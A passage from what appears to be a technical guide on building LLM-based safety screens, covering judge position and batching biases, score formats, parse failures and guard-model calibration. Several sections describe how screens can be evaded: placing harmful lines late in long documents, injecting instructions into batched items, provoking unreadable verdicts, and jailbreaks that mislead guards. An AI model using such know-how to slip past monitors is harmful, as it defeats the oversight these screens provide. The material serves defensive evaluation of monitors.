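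### Several criteria in one prompt

A screen may ask for several scores at once, such as scores for deception, data theft and damage to files. Xu and colleagues also rotated the order in which criteria appeared, using prompts that gave a range of 1 to 5 without describing each score. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion they tested.

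Qwen3.5-9B's scores for "engagement" were 0.52 points above their average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below it when the criterion came fourth. The largest shift in any average was 0.80 points. The order of scores had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-120B, but its scores moved by 0.25 to 0.30 points on average when the criteria changed places. Fixing one kind of order effect therefore doesn't fix the other. Adding a fourth criterion at the top of a prompt may shift the scores on the existing three.

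### Why removing the bias may not improve agreement

Averaging scores over all ten orders cancels the position effect by design. Xu and colleagues compared how well these averages and ten repeated runs in the usual order correlated with human scores on HANNA and SummEval. Averaging over orders clearly improved the correlation, by 0.018 to 0.083, in eight of twelve combinations of judge and dataset, and made no clear difference in the other four.

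Averaging out a judge's lean may not improve its correlation with people's scores, partly because a correlation ignores any shift that affects all scores equally. If the lean adds half a point to every text's score, removing it leaves the correlation unchanged. The judge's other errors also remain after averaging, and people disagree among themselves. A screen that uses a threshold may still need the correction, because an extra half point on every score can push a whole group of messages over the threshold.

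Where averaging scores across different scale orders helped, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8% of the gain, because at temperature 0 the judge mostly gives the same score each time.

Which text scored highest was less stable than the correlations. On three of the datasets, each prompt had four texts to compare. When Xu and colleagues replaced the scores from the usual order with averages over ten orders, the top text changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall bias, yet its top text changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may explain some of these changes, because whole-number scores leave many texts tied and averaging over ten orders can separate them without reversing a ranking.

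### "Safe" and "unsafe" in both orders

Suppose a judge returns a probability that a message is unsafe, and the screen blocks it at 60% or above. The log-odds model that Cai and colleagues used for pairs also works for a single message:

log-odds when "unsafe" is listed last = c + d

log-odds when "unsafe" is listed first = c − d

The content of the message determines c, and d is the judge's bias towards the last option. Xu and colleagues fitted a similar model to their five-point scores, with an extra term for leniency. Adding the position term significantly improved the fit in 23 of 24 cases. The next table uses an invented value of d = 0.8.

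| Message | Probability without the pull | "Unsafe" first | "Unsafe" last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Borderline | 55% | 35% | 73% |
| Clearly dangerous | 98% | 96% | 99% |

The clear messages get the same verdict in both orders. The borderline message passes at 35% in one order and fails at 73% in the other. With these numbers, the verdict depends on the order for every message whose probability without the pull lies between 40% and 77%. The harm depends on how many messages fall in that range, and attackers who rewrite messages until they look innocent will probably produce some that do.

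Suppose the team set its 60% threshold with "unsafe" last, and a colleague later edits the prompt to put "unsafe" first. The team would have to lower the threshold to 23% to keep blocking the same messages. Otherwise, the screen would let through messages it used to block, without raising an error.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives some evidence that option order affects safety judgements. It turned seven safety datasets into two-option questions, with (A) for flagging the content and (B) for leaving it alone. On about 200 descriptions of moral and immoral actions, Gemma-2-9B had a false positive rate of 26% and a miss rate of 6%. With the options swapped, the rates were 4% and 46%. Accuracy fell only from about 84% to 75%, which understates the increase in misses. This is one model on one dataset, and the swap can't show whether the model preferred the first position or the letter A.

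The team therefore has to fix the prompt before setting the threshold, including the order of the options and the criteria, and any worked examples. Wang and colleagues found that rearranging the same examples changed 10% to 33% of answers, and that putting them after the text instead of before it cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 percentage points. If the screen averages scores over three orders, the team should set the threshold on averages over the same three. If anyone edits the prompt later, the team has to check the threshold again.

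As with pairs, the team can do a first check without labels by running a few hundred real messages with the options in both orders and counting how many cross the threshold when the order changes. If only a handful do, one fixed order is probably good enough. If many do, the screen could rerun only the messages near the threshold in two more orders, which takes much less compute than running every message three times.

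### Several items in one prompt

Putting 25 messages into one prompt saves money because the instructions appear only once, but it also makes the other 24 messages part of the context for each verdict. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how this affects verdicts on harmful social-media comments and short student answers. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items per task, both alone and in random batches of 25.

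Regrouping the same items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. In four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, regrouping changed 6% to 15% of decisions. Decisions on easy items changed less often, with 3% to 4% changing on star ratings for reviews.

For the five smaller models, batching moved AUROC by no more than 0.033, so a team that checked only overall performance would probably have approved it. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in two batch arrangements and e₁₂ is the share of items that are wrong in both, then

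flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

When two arrangements of the scale are each wrong on 25% of items, and both are wrong on the same 18%, they have the same accuracy but disagree on 14% of items.

The threshold can shift as well. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when given them one at a time and only 31% in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835. A team that set its threshold on single comments and then switched to batches would flag far fewer comments.

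Xie and Alanwar traced the effect to two sources by editing the models' answers partway through. Replacing the earlier verdicts with ones from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on the next item, and replacing the other items' texts changed 9% to 26%. This is worrying for a security screen because some of those texts may come from an attacker. Xie and Alanwar also cite earlier work in which an instruction hidden in one item corrupted the answers to others.

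Majority voting reduces the variation only slowly. Most of the variation came from the order of the other items and from the item's own place in the list, but some came from which items shared the prompt, and reshuffling the same 25 can't remove that part. A majority vote over nine shuffles still left 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches. The majority of fifteen different batches disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8% to 18% of items. Where the two differed, the batch majority matched the human labels more often for some models, so the single-item verdict can't be assumed correct.

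There is also a case for batching. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) tested batches of up to 1,000 items across 963,151 classifications. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, batches of 25 to 100 cut the cost of tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) by more than 80% and lost less than 2 points of accuracy. But the experiment used a single shuffled order, so it couldn't show how many verdicts depended on the other items in the batch. Xie and Alanwar also report that *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared screening abstracts one at a time with screening them in batches of 20, and that between 1% and 27% of decisions changed.

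They advise judging unclear items one per prompt and cutting the cost by caching the instructions, so that the provider stores them and charges less for each reuse. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 300 per message and cached tokens at a tenth of the price, a single-message prompt costs as much as 500 ordinary input tokens. Without caching, it would cost 2,300, or 380 per message in a batch of 25. For a screen that blocks messages, single-message prompts seem worth the extra cost over batching, because the verdict doesn't depend on the other messages in the batch.

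### Early and late passages in long documents

The position of a dangerous passage in a long document may still affect a judge's output. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) built inputs of about 1,500 tokens from unrelated sentences, a quarter of them hateful, offensive or toxic. They put the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the input and asked three small open-weight models to list them.

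The models' recall was generally highest when the harmful sentences came first and lowest when they came last. Mistral was a partial exception, doing slightly better on two of the three datasets when the harmful sentences were in the middle third. Adding harmless sentences around a fixed number of harmful ones also lowered recall. The inputs had no plot or argument, so the models may perform differently on real documents. Still, an attacker who knows about either effect can put the dangerous lines at the end of a long attachment.

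Studies of prompt injection, in which text inside a document is written to act as instructions to the AI model reading it, found related position effects in specially trained detectors. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) reported the highest accuracy for instructions at the beginning. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025), detectors trained on injections in one position did much worse on injections in other positions, though those trained on injections in the middle generalized best. A labelled set with every attack in the opening paragraph would not reveal this weakness.

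Scoring a document in short pieces treats late and early passages the same, but it makes the right threshold depend on the document's length. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a detector that slides a small window along the text and uses the highest window score for the whole document. AUROC was at least 0.998 at every length from 20 to 2,000 words, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the detector flagged every harmless document of 2,000 words.

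A longer document has more windows, so it has more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless window independently had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a document with 400 windows would cross it 98% of the time. Separate thresholds for short and long documents would help a good deal but wouldn't fully solve the problem. At 2,000 words, even the highest threshold that still caught every injected document would have flagged 30% of the harmless ones.

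## Scores read from token probabilities compared with written verdicts

If a judge answers only "safe" or "unsafe", a team whose screen blocks too many harmless messages cannot fix this by raising a threshold, because there is no score to apply one to.

### Five answer formats

If an email asks the accounts department to change a supplier's bank details, a judge could report on it in at least five ways, from the least structured to the most.

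A language-model judge could write an opinion of an email, for instance that the request is urgent and typical of invoice fraud, although the sender's address matches earlier emails. A person can use this opinion, but a program can only store it or search it for words. Turning it into a verdict takes another step, usually a second call to a model, which can misread the opinion.

A language-model judge can return a label, such as "block". A program can act on the label immediately and count errors against a labelled set. But the label doesn't distinguish a near-certain fraud from a message that looked only slightly suspicious, so the screen's recall and false positive rate are fixed.

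A judge could give a number on a scale. A scale of 1 to 5 gives the operator four useful thresholds, since a threshold of 1 blocks everything. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that people and judges agreed most closely on a scale of 0 to 5. On that scale, a panel of judges was about as consistent as a panel of people when rating toxic text (0.963 against 0.953, where 1 is perfect), but far less consistent when rating summaries (0.573 against 0.930). The result for toxic text is encouraging for screening, though judges that agree with each other can all be wrong.

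The judge could fill in a checklist of yes/no questions, such as whether the email asks for a payment or demands secrecy, and a program could add up the answers. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) grades chatbot answers in a similar way, with a point for each criterion met. The operator can see which checks failed and give some more weight than others. But a plain sum treats all the checks alike, so an email with one decisive sign of fraud scores only 1 out of 5 on a five-question checklist. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which covers answers to medical questions, has a stricter rule for correctness: one incorrect sentence fails the whole answer. If one failed check is likewise enough to flag an email, each extra check adds false alarms, just as each extra window does in a long document.

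There is little evidence that judges handle checklists better than ratings. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded 67 practice medical consultations against a checklist and agreed moderately with human graders (0.41). Agreement was 0.85 on the stations that involved only talking to a patient. Model ratings of fluency and naturalness on a 1–5 scale matched human ratings poorly, but the human raters hardly agreed with each other either, and the comparison covered only 12 dialogues.

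Finally, a program can ignore the written answer and calculate a score from the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer.

### How a probability-weighted score works

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Where the next token is a score from 1 to 5, the program normally keeps only the most likely one. The other four probabilities also contain information, and a weighted average uses them:

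score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

Here s is each possible score and p(s) is its probability. Dividing by the sum of the p(s) corrects for any probability given to tokens that aren't scores. The formula became well known through G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the model first writes out the evaluation steps, then scores the text, and the program divides the weighted average by the highest score.

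Suppose a judge rates the danger of two emails from 1 to 5.

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Written score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email one | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2 | 3.05 |
| Email two | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.60 |

Both emails have a written score of 2, so no threshold on written scores can separate them. A threshold of 2.5 on the mean score blocks email one and allows email two.

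Summaries other than the mean can also be useful. An operator who cares mainly about serious attacks might prefer to set a threshold on the probability of a 4 or a 5, which the judge put at 40% for email one and zero for email two. The spread of the probabilities can matter too, because a mean of 3 can come from a judge that is sure of a 3 or from one split evenly between 1 and 5, and the second case probably deserves human review. *AXIS* (2025), a paper on explaining anomalies in time series, adds a measure of confidence based on normalized entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one score and 1 when it is spread evenly across the scores. The normalized entropy is 0.89 for email one and 0.53 for email two.

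Setting a threshold requires only that the probabilities rank items well, not that they be accurate. Their accuracy has to be checked separately.

### The most likely score against the mean

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the mean score is better than the most likely score. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which is specialized for evaluation. They judged 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous.

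The judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, scored both answers in one prompt, or just named the better one. They did each task with and without first writing a brief explanation. Picking the correct winner earned one point, and a tie earned half a point. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, task, dataset and prompt.

The results for separate scoring are the most relevant to a screen that sees one item at a time. These are accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent:

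| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Most likely score, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Most of the gain from using the mean score comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on 17% of pairs. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, whereas a tie counts as half right. That adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 points, of the 4.0 gained. For Llama, which had ties on 35% of pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. On pairs that weren't tied, the two methods did about equally well.

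A screening threshold can't separate messages with tied scores. A team that can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless messages might find that blocking everything scored 4 or 5 produces a false alarm rate of 6%, while blocking only the 5s produces a rate of 0.2% but misses most attacks. Asking the judge for finer scores doesn't reliably help. When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scale from 9 to 99 points, the tie rate of GPT-4o's most likely scores rose slightly, to 20%, and the accuracy of those scores fell by 2.3 points. Llama's tie rate fell to 24%, but its accuracy didn't improve. Models probably favour a few round numbers however many scores are available.

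Some summaries are more cautious than the mean, such as one that subtracts a penalty from it when the judge gives some probability to much lower scores. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama's from 79.3% to 79.9%. A danger score would need the opposite adjustment, upwards when there is some probability of a much higher score, but gains this small don't seem worth the extra complication.

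On RewardBench's safety subset, the advantage of the mean score depended on whether the prompt asked for reasoning. Without reasoning, the mean beat the most likely score for all four judges, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. With reasoning, it helped only GPT-4o, made little or no difference to Mistral and Prometheus, and made Llama worse by 3.2 points. Even this subset tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, so it doesn't directly measure how well a mean score would separate dangerous messages from harmless ones.

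### What reasoning adds and what it does to the scores

An analyst who opens an alarm that shows only a score of 4 has to work out what was wrong with the message. A written verdict that mentions, for example, changed bank details saves the analyst time and gives the sender something to dispute on appeal. Reasoning written before the verdict can also prevent a hasty label, because a model's later tokens depend on its earlier ones.

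An explanation written after the score can't have influenced it. The prompt in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* asks for the total score first and then the explanation. In that order, the judge would justify a score of 2 for email one, and its explanation need not reflect the 40% chance of a 4 or a 5. A reviewer could easily mistake that explanation for the judge's actual reasons.

Putting the reasoning first, however, reduces the benefit of using the mean. Once the model has written an argument for one score, it gives the others little probability, so the mean ends up close to the written score. In the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, the typical spread (standard deviation) of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 points with it. Dropping the reasoning raised accuracy on separate scoring by an average of 6.5 points when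 the mean was used, but by only 1.4 points when the most likely score was used.

When naming the better of two answers, however, all three small judges did better with reasoning, and Prometheus fell from 75% to 33% on MT-Bench without it. The study used only one reasoning prompt per task and had the judges give only a brief explanation, so the results may not carry over to models trained to reason at length.

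Tests of models with built-in reasoning are more favourable. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off. With it on, they were generally more accurate on RewardBench and about 6% more consistent when the test introduced biases such as position or a claimed majority opinion. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) made a similar comparison on three benchmarks and found that the possible gain from choosing the better mode for each item was smaller for larger models, because they already judged well without reasoning.

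Accuracy of this kind is a poor guide to how well a screen works when it can tolerate very few false alarms. To test that case, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to classify text as safe or unsafe. They tested it on nine safety datasets, with the threshold set so that at most 1% of safe items were flagged. Recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

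On the XSTest dataset, the reasoning version caught 97.4% of unsafe items and flagged 17.9% of safe ones at the ordinary cut-off of 50%. When the threshold was raised to limit false alarms to 1%, it caught none, because too many safe items scored as high as the unsafe ones. Chegini and colleagues traced the problem by stopping the reasoning after each token and measuring the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, that probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued.

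Reasoning still improved accuracy at the 50% cut-off for most of the models Chegini and colleagues tested, and it generally improved AUROC too. Wang, Zhang and Choi found the opposite for separate scoring, perhaps because they graded the quality of answers while Chegini and colleagues classified content. But both studies found that reasoning made the judges more confident in whichever answer they reached. An operator who can accept flagging 10% of harmless items may well want reasoning, while one limited to 1% should first test the judge with and without it.

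Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, this raised the recall of the reasoning model QwQ-32B at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1%, though reasoning still did worse overall than no reasoning. The second was to average the scores produced with and without reasoning. They tested this on a different task, checking whether a source document supported the answers. On one dataset, recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. Averaging requires two calls per item. Claude Code's auto mode, which screens an AI agent's actions, instead runs a one-token check first and reasons only about the actions that the check flags.

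There is also a statistical reason for caution about a score read after one piece of reasoning. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for grading image captions, writes the full probability of a score as

p(s) = Σ p(s | R) · p(R)

where R stands for each line of reasoning the model might have written. A single run gives only p(s | R) for the reasoning that happened to come out. If half of the possible arguments end in a confident 5 and half in a confident 1, the proper mean is 3, but every single run reports a score near 1 or 5. The only way to find out is to run the reasoning several times.

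### Do strict formats make judges worse?

A program can read a model's answer more easily if the answer has a fixed layout such as JSON, which uses named fields, for instance a "verdict" field containing "block". Developers can request the layout in the prompt or use constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing any token that would break the layout.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that strict output formats harm reasoning. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on tasks such as school mathematics and joining the last letters of several words. JSON mode, in which the provider enforces valid JSON, usually did worst. On the letters task, though, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode responses all put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the reasoning came too late to help. On classification tasks, which are closer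 to screening, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

Later studies have tried to identify which part of the process causes the loss. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy on mathematics, science and logic problems by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. The paper also tested four fairly recent commercial models, and three of them lost little or no accuracy from the request. Answering in ordinary text and converting the answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Raspanti and colleagues in which constrained decoding improved models' translations of text into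 formal logic.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt, the format and the reasoning the same and switched only the enforcement on or off. On the letters task, enforcement with a check for valid answers added about 3 to 6 points for each of six models. They also prove that it can't reduce the probability of the correct answer under these conditions. If y is the correct answer and Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens (multiplied over the steps, if the answer has several tokens), then

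probability with the constraint = p(y) / Z

and Z is never greater than 1.

Suppose a judge gives "block" a probability of 50%, "allow" 30%, and other openings such as "This" 20%. Restricting the judge to "block" and "allow" removes the 20% and divides the rest by 0.8, which gives 62.5% and 37.5%. The correct answer becomes more likely, but so does the wrong one, and their ratio stays the same. For a one-token verdict, the constraint therefore prevents unusable answers but doesn't make the judge better at telling dangerous items from harmless ones. The proof also assumes that the correct answer is among the permitted ones. That assumption fails when a message should go to a person but the form offers only "block" and "allow".

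Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in free text and 52.5% in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in the tests by Lee and colleagues, which used simple forms. Fan's prompt required a long form with fields for the known values, the approach and a verification of the solution, and Claude Haiku 4.5 often ran out of space before completing it. GPT-4o-mini's loss of 28 points persisted even with four times the space, so running out of space doesn't fully explain the losses.

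Forced function calling, in which the model must answer by filling in the inputs of a piece of software, gave the worst result in Fan's tests. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% because it filled in the fields without any reasoning. When the models reasoned in ordinary text before filling in the form, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about 80% of the accuracy it had lost by answering in JSON, and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. According to Fan, a study by Yuan and colleagues (2026) found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which fits the small effects Fan found on easy problems.

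These were mostly mathematics and logic problems, which need long reasoning more than judging most spam does. For a screen, the main risk is a form that puts the verdict before the reasons or asks for so much detail that the model runs out of room. A short form with the reasons first, or a single label with no reasons, avoids both problems.

### When the provider returns only text

Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, but a developer can estimate them by running the same prompt many times at temperature 1, where each score comes up about as often as its probability implies. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) estimated its G-Eval scores from 20 runs.

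Email one has a true mean of 3.05. The average of five runs would fall below the threshold of 2.5 about one time in six, letting the email through. With 20 runs, that would happen less than 2% of the time. But 20 runs are too few to distinguish a probability of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, which may matter at a very low false positive rate, and they cost up to 20 times as much. If the judge reasons before scoring, repeated runs have one advantage over a single reading of the probabilities, because they average over different lines of reasoning.

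A cheaper option is to prompt the judge to write a confidence score from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared these scores with token probabilities, using QwQ-32B on the nine safety datasets with false alarms limited to 1%.

| Average recall at a 1% false positive rate | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

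Stated confidence without reasoning caught nothing on five of the nine datasets, even though the two kinds of score ranked items similarly, with a correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the stated numbers. If the judge gives 3% of harmless messages the highest confidence it ever states, any threshold that blocks anything will block at least 3% of harmless messages, so the only way to stay under 1% is to block nothing.

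When the model reasons first, its stated confidence does nearly as well as token probabilities overall, and it did better on three of the nine datasets. A team without access to probabilities could try using stated confidence, provided it checks how many harmless messages get the top score. Repeated sampling is safer if the budget allows.

### Unreadable answers

A parse failure occurs when the program can't find a verdict in the judge's answer because the model refused, ran out of space or broke the format. The failure rate varies widely with the format. In tests by Tam and colleagues, 0.09% of Claude 3 Haiku's answers on a medical diagnosis task were unreadable in JSON, compared with 87% in YAML, a similar format. The models they tested are old, but a team that changes its model or format should count the failures again.

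The program also needs a rule for answers it cannot read. Wang, Zhang and Choi gave them the minimum score of 1, which is reasonable for grading chatbots, where a low score is a penalty. On a danger scale the minimum means "safe", so a developer who copied the rule into a screen would let every unreadable case through. *AXIS* uses what it calls a conservative default when a score is unclear, but which default is conservative depends on whether a high score means danger or safety.

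Blocking every item with an unreadable answer also blocks many harmless ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 items, the screen raised 999 false alarms. If 1% of answers were unreadable, blocking those items would stop nearly 1,000 more harmless ones. Allowing them would let through only about one of the 100 dangerous items if failures were random. But they may not be random, because an attacker can write a message that makes the judge refuse or ramble. For most screens, the best rule seems to be to retry once and send the item to a person if the answer is still unreadable.

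Unreadable verdicts can also distort a test. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the rules of research integrity, reports how often each of its two judges returned a readable verdict, then gives their agreement on the 20,548 cases where both did (96.3%). Without the first figure, readers couldn't tell whether the hardest cases had been left out. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also treats readability and the fallback rule as part of a judge's reliability. When a verdict can't be read, a security team should count the item under the verdict the fallback rule would give it, so that a dangerous message allowed through by a parse failure counts as a miss.

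Constrained decoding prevents most formatting errors, but it can't guarantee a meaningful answer. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to write in XML, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points. Many of its answers were valid XML but had a placeholder where the solution belonged, such as an instruction to solve the problem.

Reading token probabilities removes the need to find a verdict in the model's written answer. Chegini and colleagues ended the prompt partway through the answer, where the label belonged, and compared the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. A program can make this comparison even when the model was about to write something else. If "Unsafe" has a probability of 3% and "Safe" 1%, rescaling them to add up to 100% gives "Unsafe" 75%, even though the model was 96% likely to write neither. In some of their tests, Wang, Zhang and Choi guarded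 against this by accepting a position in the text only if the possible scores together had more than half of the probability there. A screen can apply the same check and treat any answer that fails it as a parse failure.

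## Whether guard models' confidence matches the labels

A guard model is a language model further trained specifically to label a chatbot's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. A guard model usually writes a one-word label, sometimes followed by the type of harm. An operator can therefore get a score by taking the probabilities of the two possible words and rescaling them to add up to 100%.

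A guard model's score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the message is unsafe only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the messages it scores at 0.95 are unsafe, and likewise for every other score. With a calibrated guard, a team could estimate from the scores alone how many of today's blocks were false alarms.

### Expected calibration error

The usual test sorts labelled messages into bins by the guard's confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts. Confidence here is the probability the guard gives to the label it chose, so it never falls below 50%. If the guard gives a message a 3% chance of being unsafe, its verdict is "safe" with 97% confidence.

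Suppose one bin holds 200 items that the guard labelled unsafe, with a mean score of 0.95, and 150 of them are unsafe. The guard was right 75% of the time, so the gap is 0.20. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total. If the labelled set has 1,000 items, this bin adds 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, to the ECE.

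The absolute value doesn't show whether the guard was too confident or not confident enough. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) therefore also reports a signed gap, which is positive for overconfidence. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a bin. If 100 "unsafe" verdicts at 95% confidence are right 90% of the time, and 100 "safe" verdicts at the same confidence are always right, the bin's gap is zero.

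A low ECE also doesn't make a guard useful. If 1% of messages are unsafe and a guard estimates a 1% chance that each message is unsafe, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5.

### Nine guards on twelve datasets

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the ECE of nine guards. All nine can classify responses, and six can also classify prompts. Of the twelve datasets, seven contained ordinary prompts, four contained responses, and one, from the HarmBench project, contained jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety training) and chatbots' responses to them. The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over datasets in the "ordinary" columns.

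| Guard | Prompts, ordinary | Prompts, jailbreaks | Responses, ordinary | Responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 69.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 46.2 | 24.0 | 20.8 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 21.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 54.4 | 19.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 34.9 | 18.8 | 13.1 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0 | 27.1 |
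| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8 | 19.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 | 12.9 |

Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10% as poor, and every average in the table is above that. The error also varies widely between prompt sets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one and 33.8% on another.

Six of the nine guards tended to be overconfident; the exceptions were the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge. On WildGuardMix, a large prompt dataset, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The three Llama Guards flagged only 2% to 4% of the safe prompts in that dataset but missed 35% to 61% of the unsafe ones, so an operator who trusted their confident "safe" verdicts would let many attacks through.

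Jailbreaks raised every guard's error on prompts above its ordinary average. HarmBench's plain harmful requests are a closer comparison than that average. WildGuard's error was 6% on those requests and 35% on the jailbreaks, and Llama Guard 3's was 9% and 46%. The original Llama Guard and the two Aegis guards already had errors of 50% or more on the plain requests, so jailbreaks don't explain their high error. On responses, the error rose for four guards and fell for five. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts look less like a guard's training data than the responses do.

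WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% is hard to explain by overconfidence alone. Its F1 score on the jailbreak prompts, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%, so at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If the ECE and F1 score come from the same verdicts, at least 21 of the 34.9 percentage points must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence.

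Liu and colleagues also split the responses to jailbreaks by the chatbot that wrote them. Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. They suspect that guards trained on one model's responses generalize badly to others, and Llama Guard was trained on responses from Llama models. But WildGuard's error still ranged from 9% to 37%, even though its training responses came from many models. Each group had only 33 to 69 responses, so chance alone would produce sizeable gaps. The results show that calibration varies with the source of the text, but they are weak evidence that it varies because some sources are unfamiliar to the guard.

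### Five ways to correct the scores

The five corrections below change only the guard's scores, not the guard itself. Only the first three need a labelled set. They are all easiest to follow in terms of z, the log-odds of "unsafe".

**Temperature scaling** divides z by a number T. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, which can correct an overconfident guard. In the example bin, the score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94 and the true share of 75% has log-odds of 1.10, so T = 2.68 would lower the score to 0.75. In practice, a program picks the T that gives the true labels the highest probability across the labelled set.

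**Platt scaling** replaces z with a·z + b and fits a and b to the labels. The term b can correct a guard that leans towards "unsafe" at every score. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the chance that a message is unsafe never falls as the score rises. Suppose five groups of 100 labelled messages, ordered from lowest to highest score, are 5%, 30%, 20%, 60% and 75% unsafe. The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 25%. In practice, it starts from individual messages instead of groups. It can fit almost any rising pattern, including one caused by noise, so it needs more labels than the other two methods.

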